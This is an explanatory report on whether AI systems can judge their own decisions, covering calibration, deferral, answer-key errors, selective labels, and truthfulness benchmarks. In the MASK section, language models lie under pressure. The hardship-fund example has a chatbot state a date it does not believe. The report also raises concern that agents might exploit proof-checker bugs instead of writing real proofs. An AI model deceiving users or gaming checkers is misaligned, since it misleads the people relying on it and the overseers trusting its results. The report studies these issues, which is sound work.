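# Can AI tell its correct decisions from its incorrect ones? Truthfulness, calibration and selective prediction

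## Deciding, and judging one's own decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems route customers' requests, classify documents, answer questions, forecast events and carry out whole tasks. In this report, a "decision" is any output that someone can grade right or wrong. Accuracy, the usual measure of how well a system decides, is the share of its decisions that are correct. It is an average over many cases, so it does not show whether a particular decision is correct. A system with 80% accuracy is wrong one time in five, and a person who relies on it would like to know when. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and philosophy have studied whether a decision-maker can provide that information about its own decisions.

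### Two tasks

Suppose a clerk in a benefits office decides a hundred claims a day. The clerk finishes most of them directly but hesitates over a few, perhaps because a date does not match or an income is close to the limit, and sets those aside for a supervisor. The clerk has then both decided the claims and judged which decisions were likely to be right.

Skill at deciding does not guarantee skill at judging one's own decisions. A clerk who gets five claims in a hundred wrong and sets none of them aside leaves five errors in the finished pile. A colleague who gets ten wrong but sets nine of them aside leaves one. The colleague is worse at deciding claims, but the supervisor has less reason to reread the colleague's finished pile.

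Psychologists call the first task type 1 and the second type 2. They place the second under metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, start from a table that sets right and wrong decisions against high and low confidence. For the clerk it looks like this:

| | High confidence: the clerk finishes the file | Low confidence: the clerk sets the file aside |
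|---|---|---|
| **Decision right** | Sound work at no further cost | The supervisor spends time on a file that was fine |
| **Decision wrong** | The error goes out | The supervisor has a chance to catch the error |

Accuracy depends only on how many files fall in each row. To assess the clerk's self-judgement, we look at whether the wrong files tend to fall in the right-hand column.

The philosopher Sosa makes the same distinction in *Knowing full well* (2008), where he compares a competition archer with a hunter. The competitor must shoot when their turn comes, but the hunter chooses which shots to take, so an observer can judge the hunter on both marksmanship and choice of shot. A hunter who has been drinking and shoots in a storm has chosen badly, but may still hit the animal through skill if the wind happens to drop. A well-chosen shot can also miss. Sosa concludes that the two merits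 "vary independently".

Sosa also counts holding fire as a performance, with its own aim of avoiding failure. A hunter can do it badly by passing up a shot she obviously should have taken. Likewise, the clerk could keep every error off the finished pile by setting aside all hundred files, but would then have done no useful work.

The two skills are not fully independent, though, because a person needs some skill at deciding to have any skill at judging their decisions. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who guesses throughout a two-choice task. Half the answers are right, but only by chance, so nothing in the person's thinking could separate them from the wrong ones. According to *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, a study of human perception, people's confidence generally tracks their accuracy well but carries less information than the decision itself.

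### Confidence and thresholds

One clerk's hesitation is hard to compare with another's and hard to write into a procedure, so a number is easier to use. Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that a decision is correct. Fleming and Lau point out that a rating of "4" on an arbitrary scale means little outside the experiment that produced it, whereas anyone with the records can check a probability of 0.7 against how often such decisions were correct.

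Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, describe a decision model, which scores a fixed list of options in a single pass instead of writing out an answer. In their example, a customer's parcel has arrived damaged, two photos are attached, and the model must pick the next step. The intended output is 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalating the case and 0.04 for asking for more information. The decision is to refund, with a confidence of 0.64. With a language model that writes text, researchers can instead ask for a confidence rating along with the answer, or calculate one from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, asked for ratings, and they caution that the two methods need not agree.

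Software makers do not always use "confidence" in this sense. Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, returns a field called "confidence" that is 0 when the probability is split evenly among the options and 1 when all of it is on one option, as *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) explains. With two options at 0.5 each, the field is 0, even though the model gives its choice a 50% chance of being right.

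A threshold is the confidence level below which the system does not act on its decision. If the operator sets it at 0.60, the refund for the damaged parcel goes out, but at 0.80 the case waits for a person to review it. The model and its output are the same in both cases. The best threshold depends on how much harm an error does and how much work a review takes, which the operator usually knows better than the model's developer does. *From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026) describes a similar approach in Microsoft's document software, which gives a confidence for each field it extracts so that people can review the doubtful fields first.

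### Abstaining and deferring

Below the threshold, a system can abstain, which means giving no answer, or defer, which means passing the case to a person or another system. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, also counts expressions of uncertainty and refusals on grounds of harm as abstention. The narrower sense makes it easier to follow what happens to a case. A chatbot that answers "I don't know" and stops has abstained, leaving the user's question unanswered.

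Deciding and judging one's own decision often go together. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical system that may need to say "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts or key information about the patient is missing, and so direct the case to a clinician. How much this helps depends on the clinician. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in companies, argues more generally that a system's deferral rate cannot settle whether its use is acceptable, because the rate doesn't measure what happens to the cases afterwards.

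In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, Jev grades other systems' answers, and its verdict is final if its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise a stronger model, GPT-6, makes the final judgment without seeing Jev's output. On JudgeBench, a test set for AI judges, Jev made 75 errors. GPT-6 was right on 60 of those items and wrong on 15, so even a perfect signal of Jev's errors would have left 15 of them uncorrected.

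Allahyar and colleagues use "deferral" for a rule that the operator applies after the model has produced its probabilities, with any threshold the operator chooses. Abstention in their system is an extra option, "I don't know", which the model can pick like any other and learns to pick in training. An operator can use both, accepting "I don't know" when the model selects it and deferring any other answer whose probability falls below the threshold.

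Tests of Jev show how much these two routes can differ. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) gave Jev the option of handing a question to a stronger model and told it to do so when unsure. On a set of real tasks, Jev chose this option for 1.6% of the items, and for only 3 of the 40 it got wrong. Yet its confidence was usually lower on errors of its own making than on right answers. An operator could have used that difference by setting a confidence threshold, but Jev's own choices hardly reflected it.

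Psychologists call the assessment of one's own work monitoring, and the use of that assessment to decide what to do next control. When a clerk doubts a decision and therefore sets the file aside, the doubt comes from monitoring and setting the file aside is control. If a system makes a single classification, an operator can exercise control on its behalf. That is harder with an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists what an agent must judge correctly along the way, including what it does not know, when to verify information and when the task is finished. A person who sees only the end result cannot make those judgements for it.

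### Three systems with the same accuracy

Three hypothetical systems illustrate the difference between the two tasks. Each decides the same 1,000 benefit claims, getting 800 right and 200 wrong.

| System | Confidence | Decisions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| A | 0.70 | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| A | 0.45 | 200 | 90 | 110 |
| B | 0.80 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| C | 1.00 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
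| C | 0.99 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

System A's confidence ratings are sensible but imperfect. System B gives every decision the same confidence rating. System C follows Servajean and Servajean's example of a hypothetical participant who is 100% confident in every correct response and 99% confident in every incorrect one.

The benefits office can't use accuracy to decide which of the three to trust to work alone, because all three are 80% accurate. If the office ignores the confidence column and sends out every decision, it will send 200 wrong letters whichever one it uses.

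The systems differ in how useful the column is to a supervisor who has time to reread 200 files. With System A, the supervisor would naturally choose the group at 0.45, which contains 110 of the errors. System B gives no basis for choosing, and 200 files picked at random would contain about 40 errors. With System C, the 200 files at 0.99 are exactly the 200 errors, so rereading them would catch every error. But if the office had not checked its past decisions, a supervisor who took 0.99 as the probability that a decision was correct would expect about two errors among those files and would probably not reread any of them. System C is therefore the best of the three only for an office that has made that check.

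Real systems with similar accuracy can differ in this way too. Servajean and Servajean had language models label sentences as positive or negative and rate their confidence in each label. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp showed no difference in labelling skill, but GPT-5's ratings separated its right labels from its wrong ones more efficiently. The gap was moderate, much smaller than the one between B and C, but an office choosing between the two models on skill alone would have missed it.

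Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about how developers test agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Accuracy does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts autonomously, because then no one reviews its work before it takes effect.

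Review is a weaker safeguard if the reviewer cannot tell where to look. Farrell (2026), in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, argues that accounting firms face this problem because AI output looks excellent everywhere, which makes the parts that need scrutiny harder to find. This is an opinion piece, not a measurement, but it describes System B's situation, where every file looks equally good.

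What a system needs to convey also depends on its role. Servajean and Servajean distinguish AI that decides alone, such as a car that needs no human oversight, from AI that decides jointly with people and AI that only advises them, such as software that flags a scan for a radiologist. A system that decides alone has to estimate its uncertainty and adjust its actions accordingly. One that works with people must also report that uncertainty in a form they will interpret correctly, which System C would fail to do.

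### What the example leaves open

The table assumes that 800 decisions are right. A decision on a benefit claim can be checked against rules, but doctors can disagree about a diagnosis, and a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is not plainly wrong if the day stays dry. Before counting right decisions, one has to settle what counts as right and who decides that. Many systems also explain their decisions in sentences, and one can ask whether each sentence is true and whether it matches what the system itself takes to be true.

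A system's confidence numbers can then be judged on calibration and discrimination. They are calibrated if, for example, decisions at 0.80 are right 80% of the time, and System C's 0.99 is badly miscalibrated. They discriminate if they separate right decisions from wrong ones, which System B's constant 0.80 cannot do. Every measure of either property misses something. Using the numbers also means working out how many cases to leave to the system, how many errors will remain among them, and whether the person who takes the rest will do any better.

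A system may not need to recognise its own errors to replace human judgement, even though a clerk who never had doubts would worry a supervisor. The system might make few enough errors for an office to tolerate, or a second system might catch them. Human clerks also fail to recognise some of their own mistakes.

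## What makes a decision correct

Researchers measure how well a system judges its own decisions by comparing its confidence with a record of which decisions were right. Making that record requires a standard of correctness. The main standards are a later outcome, agreement among experts, a formal check, and a rubric that a person or a model applies. None suits every decision, and mistakes in the record can make a system's self-judgement look worse or better than it is.

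### Four standards

Under an outcome standard, a decision to lend is correct if the borrower repays. This standard doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the outcome takes time to observe, and the recorded outcome is often a substitute for the one that matters. Courts want to know which defendants will commit another offence, but their records show who was arrested again. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this problem.

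A decision is correct by expert agreement if qualified people would make the same one. Medical datasets use this standard when their answers come from radiologists' readings of scans.

A formal check is a set of fixed rules that a program can apply, such as a software test. It is fast and gives the same result every time, but it covers only what its author wrote into it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems repair real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the repairs that passed the tests, in many cases because the code was hard to read or broke the project's conventions.

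A rubric lists criteria, and a person or a model judges whether the output meets them. Rubrics suit essays, advice and conversations, where no program can check the result. If a model applies the rubric, someone has to check its judgments, usually against human judgments, and the rubric then depends on expert agreement. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a global health study, a model judge counts as equivalent to the human consensus only if there is a 95% probability that the difference between them lies within limits fixed in advance.

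### Cases that divide the standards

A bet that wins £10 with a probability of 80% and otherwise loses £10 gains £6 on average, so taking it is sound, even though it loses one time in five. When it loses, taking it was a wrong decision if we judge by outcome, but a correct one if we judge by whether the bettor estimated the odds well and acted on them.

A system can also reach a right answer by bad reasoning. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count this as a failure of reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the rival view that "a win is a win", meaning that an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has still shown capability. They reply that a test is supposed to predict how the agent will behave in practice, and a shortcut may stop working if the task changes slightly.

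Either standard can be used, as long as the system's confidence is about the same thing that is being graded. A system can be 80% confident that the bet will win and almost certain that it is worth taking, and one loss would not show that either judgment was wrong.

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain, followed by a dry day, is harder to grade. We can treat it as the decision "it will rain", made with a confidence of 0.70, and mark that decision wrong. But we can judge the confidence only over many days, by checking whether rain follows about 70 of every 100 such forecasts. The Brier score instead gives each forecast a penalty, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). For a 70% forecast, the penalty is 0.49 on a dry day and 0.09 on a wet one. If the chance of rain really is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an average penalty of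 0.21, while one who says 90% averages 0.25. Rabanser and colleagues use this score for AI agents and note that it rewards reporting one's true beliefs.

Experts may disagree about what a medical scan shows. Suppose two radiologists each look for a tumour in the same 100 scans and disagree about 10. Whatever a system answers on those 10, it contradicts one of them, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 95%, even if it is right every time. A third reader could break the tie, which would make the label a majority opinion, or a later biopsy could settle the matter, which would base the label on an outcome. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations, therefore asks the makers of datasets to state who decided on the labels and how, and to highlight labels at high risk of bias.

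Adding readers does not help if they share a bias. If a dataset shows less disease in one group of patients, the disease may really be less common in that group, or doctors may be missing cases. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, observational data alone cannot show which is true, and finding out may take a dedicated study.

Some questions have no agreed answer. A council might ask whether its hardship fund should favour families with children or the people who have waited longest. No later event will show which is right, and a survey of experts would only reveal their preferences. A rubric can include an answer, but only because somebody chose it. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) warns against using factual labels as a shortcut in such cases. For example, courts use predictions of reoffending when they decide on bail, but the probability that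 a defendant will reoffend does not determine whether detention is justified.

If the council adopts a policy, we can at least check whether each decision follows it. A confidence of 0.90 then means a 90% chance that the decision follows the policy, which may or may not be fair.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes the decision itself determines whether anyone will learn the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans, where D'Amour was a consultant. The company had no repayment records for the applicants its loan officers had refused.

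Suppose loan officers approved 700 of 1,000 applications and refused 300. A developer runs an AI system on the same applications to see which ones it would have approved.

| | Officers approved | Officers refused |
|---|---|---|
| **System would approve** | 650: 610 repaid, 40 defaulted | 100: outcome unknown |
| **System would refuse** | 50: 20 repaid, 30 defaulted | 200: outcome unknown |

Of the officers' 700 loans, 70 went bad, a default rate of 10%. The system would have approved 650 of those loans, of which 40 went bad, or about 6%. It would also have lent to 100 people whom the officers refused. Its overall default rate could therefore be anywhere from 40 in 750, about 5%, if all of those people had repaid, to 140 in 750, about 19%, if all had defaulted. The records are consistent with any rate in that range, from about half the officers' rate to nearly double it.

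A count of correct decisions is just as inconclusive. Where the system is stricter than the officers, it avoids 30 of their mistakes and makes 20 new ones, a net gain of 10. The 100 disputed refusals could raise or lower that by as much as 100, so the system might make anywhere from 90 fewer to 110 more correct decisions than the officers. The 200 applicants whom both would refuse do not affect the comparison, because the system and the officers are either both right or both wrong about each one.

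The 100 would not necessarily have defaulted at the same 6% rate as the others. As D'Amour explains, the officers may have acted on things they noticed but did not record.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Their method, contraction, starts with the cases that the most lenient person approved, because more outcomes are known there. The algorithm then refuses the riskiest of these cases until its approval rate matches a stricter person's, so that the two failure rates can be compared. D'Amour describes a newer method, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, that combines the records of two human procedures from a randomised trial. This narrows the range of possible values for an AI system working alone, but does not give a single figure.

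*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that applicants who look so unpromising that every officer would refuse them never appear in the labelled data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single figure, but only by assuming that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval and that the officers used no relevant information beyond the records.

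The missing outcomes also limit what a lender can learn about the system's confidence. If the system gives each of the 100 disputed approvals a confidence of 0.90, nobody can check whether about 90 of the applicants would have repaid, even though these are the loans the lender would make only because the system recommended them.

### Wrong answer keys

Researchers usually test AI systems against an answer key, and keys contain mistakes. In one problem from SciBench, a set of textbook science questions, event A has a probability of 0.8, event B has 0.5, and "A or B" has 0.9. The task is to find the probability of both, which is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.4. The key has 0.9, which is impossible because A and B together can't be more likely than B. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) reports that a model gave the correct answer, which didn't match the key.

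Mistakes in test tasks can be common. *SALUS* (2026) reviewed a random sample of 200 tasks from BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 68. An update by BIRD's maintainers left 47 of those 68 tasks unchanged. Reviewers of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle emotional customers, found that 101 of its 580 tasks needed correction before release.

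Errors in the answer key lower measured accuracy, and they can also make a system seem unable to tell its right decisions from its wrong ones. Suppose System A at the benefits office only decides whether to pay or refuse each claim, and the office's key is wrong for one claim in ten, with the errors spread evenly over System A's right and wrong decisions. The office then marks a tenth of the right decisions wrong and a tenth of the wrong decisions right.

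| System A's confidence | Decisions | Actually right | Marked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 (95%) | 516 (86%) |
| 0.70 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 132 (66%) |
| 0.45 | 200 | 90 (45%) | 92 (46%) |

System A now looks overconfident, mostly in the group where it is most reliable. At 0.95 confidence, it appears to make 84 errors instead of 30, but 57 of those 84 are correct decisions marked wrong. An answer key can also make a system look more accurate than it is if it contains the same mistakes the system makes, which might happen if a similar model wrote the key.

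An agent that confidently solves a task but is wrongly marked as failing looks overconfident. Tau-bench, which tests agents on customer service work, shows this effect in practice. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records, and has to follow a written policy. An audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on the full set with those on the 26 clean tasks. Predictability, their term for how well an agent's confidence indicates its success, was higher on the clean tasks for almost every agent, and calibration improved most, as they had expected. The errors may not account for the whole improvement, because accuracy also rose and removing 24 tasks changed the mix of tasks.

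Even the number of flawed tasks depends on who does the audit. Kirgis and colleagues examined the same 50 tasks and found 25 flawed, but their verdicts matched the first audit's on only 41. The flaws included a tool for cabin upgrades that changed only the price, and answer keys that required cancellations the airline's policy did not allow. They also had two language models audit the tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35, of which their manual review confirmed 23, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which the review confirmed 24.

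Removing the 25 flawed tasks raised the average rate at which 13 agents succeeded on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The audit's method may have contributed to this increase, because its automated step considered only runs that the benchmark had marked as failures. That made it better suited to finding answer keys that fail good work than ones that pass bad work.

### Computer-checked proof

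The strictest formal check comes from mathematics. In a formal proof, every step has passed a check against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). A computer normally does the checking, and Lean is a widely used language for writing such proofs.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. People claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, so an author's confidence is poor evidence that a proof is correct. Nobody had to rely on Alpöge's confidence, because the Lean and Mathlib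 communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

They confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was right, that all 17 million lines compiled, that the code proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland had published results from several of these checks on the day of the release (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein ran separate checks and found that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

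With a checker like this, a system that writes proofs could be useful even if most of its proofs were wrong and it couldn't tell which, because the checker would reject the faulty ones. A rejection shows only that the proof is faulty, so the theorem may still be true.

The checker is software, so it can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do so unless someone asked it to. One safeguard is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker formally proved never to accept a false proof, and it was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

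A checker can't determine whether the formal statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses a large release of results by OpenAI, 290 of which came with Lean code. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from the post, the code for around 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper.

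*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before the proof existed, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. So even here the standard rests partly on expert agreement, but the experts had to agree only on a short statement and could leave the proof's 17 million lines to the checkers.

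## Truthfulness, honesty and factual accuracy

A benefits office decides claims, writes letters explaining its decisions and answers questions about the rules. Even when a decision is right, the explanation can be false. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, put more than 22,000 machine-written questions about public services to language models and compared the answers with the government's website. People caring for a child whose parents have died may be able to claim Guardian's Allowance, but an answer from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrongly limited it to guardians of a child who has died.

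Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model had the rule wrong or had it right and wrote something else. The claimant gets bad advice either way. But if the model had the rule right, it had the information it needed to recognise the error, which it may otherwise have lacked.

### Three properties

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define two properties of a system that makes statements in ordinary language, and add a third that links them. If S is any statement, then a system is:

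- truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true
- honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S
- "undeluded" if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and all its beliefs are true. Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness, because an honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods. No system that talks much is perfectly truthful, so in practice people call a system more truthful if fewer of its statements are false.

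Factual accuracy is the share of factual questions that a system answers correctly. A question the system doesn't answer counts against its accuracy but not its truthfulness, because the system has said nothing false.

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. Evans and colleagues would attribute to a system the beliefs that best predict its competent behaviour, provided those beliefs correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. But they would rather regulate truthfulness than honesty, partly because an inspector can check a statement against the facts without knowing what the system believes. They also worry that a system with many parts could resemble a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false. And if training rewards a system both for honesty and for a convenient falsehood, the system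 may come to believe the falsehood.

Since nobody can avoid every mistake, they propose a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Feasibility depends on the information the system had and on what AI could do at the time. A system can therefore be negligent about an error it did not notice. The answer about Guardian's Allowance would probably count as negligent if the model could consult the government's website, which sets out the rule.

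### Four cases

Suppose a hardship fund closes on 30 June. Early in June, a claimant asks the office's chatbot for the closing date.

| Case | Date the chatbot believes | Reply | States a falsehood? | States something it does not believe? | Answers correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere mistake | 31 July | "31 July" | Yes | No | No |
| Lie that happens to be true | 31 July | "30 June" | No | Yes | Yes |
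| Misleading true statement | 30 June | "Last year it closed on 31 May" | No | No | No |
| Silence | 30 June | None | No | No | No |

In the second case, the office has told the chatbot to hurry applicants along, so it gives a date earlier than the one it believes is correct, and the earlier date happens to be right. Whether this is a lie depends on the definition. Evans and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if it is false and the system selects it for the speaker's benefit with little regard for truth, whatever the system believes. The chatbot's statement is true, so by this definition it is not a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the more traditional definition, under which a speaker lies by stating something it believes to be false and intending the listener to accept it. By that definition, the chatbot lied.

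The last two rows have the same three verdicts, but the claimant who gets no reply knows to ask someone else, while the one who hears about last year may conclude that she is too late. Evans and colleagues call a system "broadly truthful" if it also avoids misleading people and is open about the limits of its knowledge, but they consider this standard too vague to enforce. They suggest that the listener ask a follow-up question, such as whether an impartial third party would find the statement misleading. If it was misleading, a chatbot that never states falsehoods would have to say so or decline to answer.

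### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests how often language models repeat common misconceptions. The paper distinguishes two reasons for a false answer. GPT-3 answered that 1241 times 123 is 14,812, instead of 152,643, because it had not learned to multiply. A model might also say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck because it has learned its training text well, and people often write this. Lin and colleagues call the second kind of false answer an "imitative falsehood" and expected larger models to produce more of them.

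TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. Lin, Hilton and Evans tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 in the same spirit without trying them on the model. They graded the answers themselves by literal truth, so they counted claims that are true only according to astrology as false.

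The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

The scoring rule counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that gave this answer every time would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also graded whether each answer was informative. The best model's answers were both true and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person's.

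The human figure comes from one participant, who answered 250 of the questions. That participant's answers and a second person's check of the answer key suggested that the two disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were mistakes by these two people. The 58% does not estimate how often GPT-3 was truthful in ordinary use, because the researchers chose many of the questions for being hard for GPT-3.

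TruthfulQA is now of limited use for comparing leading models. Ren and colleagues report that larger models now do better, reversing the early trend, and that most leading models score highly on tests of truthfulness. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. Ren and colleagues object to developers presenting such scores as evidence of honesty. A model that learns more facts will get more of the questions right, even if it is just as willing to state what it believes to be false.

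### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

Newer tests of factual accuracy treat a wrong answer and a missing one as different outcomes. SimpleQA, which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has 4,326 short questions. Each has a single answer, and a grader marks the reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The questions were hard for the models of 2024, and GPT-4o got fewer than half right. OpenAI's researchers used short answers because a long one can contain dozens of claims. They left open whether models that do well on short answers also do well on long ones.

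*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a set of 1,000 questions, cleaned by correcting wrong reference answers, removing overlapping questions and reducing the weight of over-represented topics. The model has to answer from memory, without searching the web. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, uses the set and summarises the results with an F1 score.

F1 combines the share of all questions that the model answers correctly with the share of its attempted answers that are correct. It is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as:

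F1 = 2 × correct answers ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

Suppose System A's 1,000 decisions were answers to questions like these. If it attempts all of them and gets 800 right, its F1 is 1,600 ÷ 2,000, or 0.80. If it declines the 200 questions on which its confidence is 0.45, it attempts 800 and gets 710 right, so its F1 is 1,420 ÷ 1,800, or about 0.79. It now gives 90 false answers instead of 200, but its score drops slightly because it also withholds 90 correct ones.

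Under this formula, declining a group of questions raises the score only if the model's accuracy on them would have been below half its current F1, or below 40% for System A. An office that minds false answers more than missing ones would want System A to decline more often than the formula rewards. AA-Omniscience, another test of factual recall, penalises wrong answers more heavily by subtracting points for them.

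### MASK

TruthfulQA and SimpleQA cannot distinguish a sincere mistake from a lie, because they do not compare the answer with what the model believes. Ren and colleagues designed MASK to make that comparison. They published 1,000 of its 1,500 examples and kept back 500 to detect models trained on the test. Each example concerns a verifiable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

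The procedure has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model a task in which a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions to check that the answers fit together.
2. A second language model reads the responses and extracts the position that each one commits to. Vague replies count as evasion. If the neutral answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief on the matter.
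3. A program compares the statement under pressure with the belief, which gives the honesty result, and the belief with the truth, which gives the accuracy result.

MASK's "accuracy" therefore measures how often the model's beliefs are true, and not how often its statements under pressure are.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of this pressure. In one, the operator's instructions contain the facts but encourage the model to give the user a false account. In another, the model has already produced a falsehood and has to stand by it or retract it. Others involve invented statistics or continuing a draft that contains falsehoods.

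Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and found that most lied in more than a third of the examples. Some of the rates were:

| Model | Share of examples in which it lied |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

None of the leading models was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. In some of the other cases, they evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Developers have since replaced all the models in the table, so these rates are not a guide to the systems in use at the end of 2026.

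The automated verdicts are imperfect, matching the researchers' hand labels in 86.4% of cases in a sample of 150. The researchers also followed up GPT-4o's responses with a question designed to remove the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of its assigned role. GPT-4o's own account of whether it had lied matched MASK's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where the verdict was a clear lie or a clearly honest answer.

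GPT-4o could often identify its own false statements when asked, because they conflicted with what it would otherwise have answered. A sincere mistake involves no such conflict, so asking the model what it really believes will produce the same wrong answer again. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B, a small model, by 12.2%, but such an instruction cannot correct a sincere mistake, because it cannot supply a fact that the model lacks.

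MASK's honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score, as it would on TruthfulQA if it always answered "No comment". The test does not cover misleading by omission. It also infers intent to deceive from the scenario without checking for it, though a model told to draft a press statement is arguably following instructions, not trying to deceive anyone. Finally, it treats the answers a model gives consistently without pressure as the model's beliefs. Other researchers look for signs of belief in a model's internal states.

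### Full Fact's benchmark

All these tests have fixed answer keys, but people also ask chatbots about rules and events that change. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began a trial with several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. Its reporters asked them a neutral question about a claim shortly before publishing a fact check of it, and again after publication. In the first five months, they recorded 39 major errors. For example, most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Full Fact's article doesn't give the number of questions asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

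Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself after the fact check was published, but two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. Where the answers did improve, the chatbots often cited Full Fact's article. This shows that they could use someone else's correction, which is easier than noticing the error unaided.

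OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact's method. Both said that the channel it used to reach the models, which is meant for software developers, differs from what most users see. Google added that the Gemini models tested were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI pointed out that some prompts contained links to social media posts, not the images or videos themselves.

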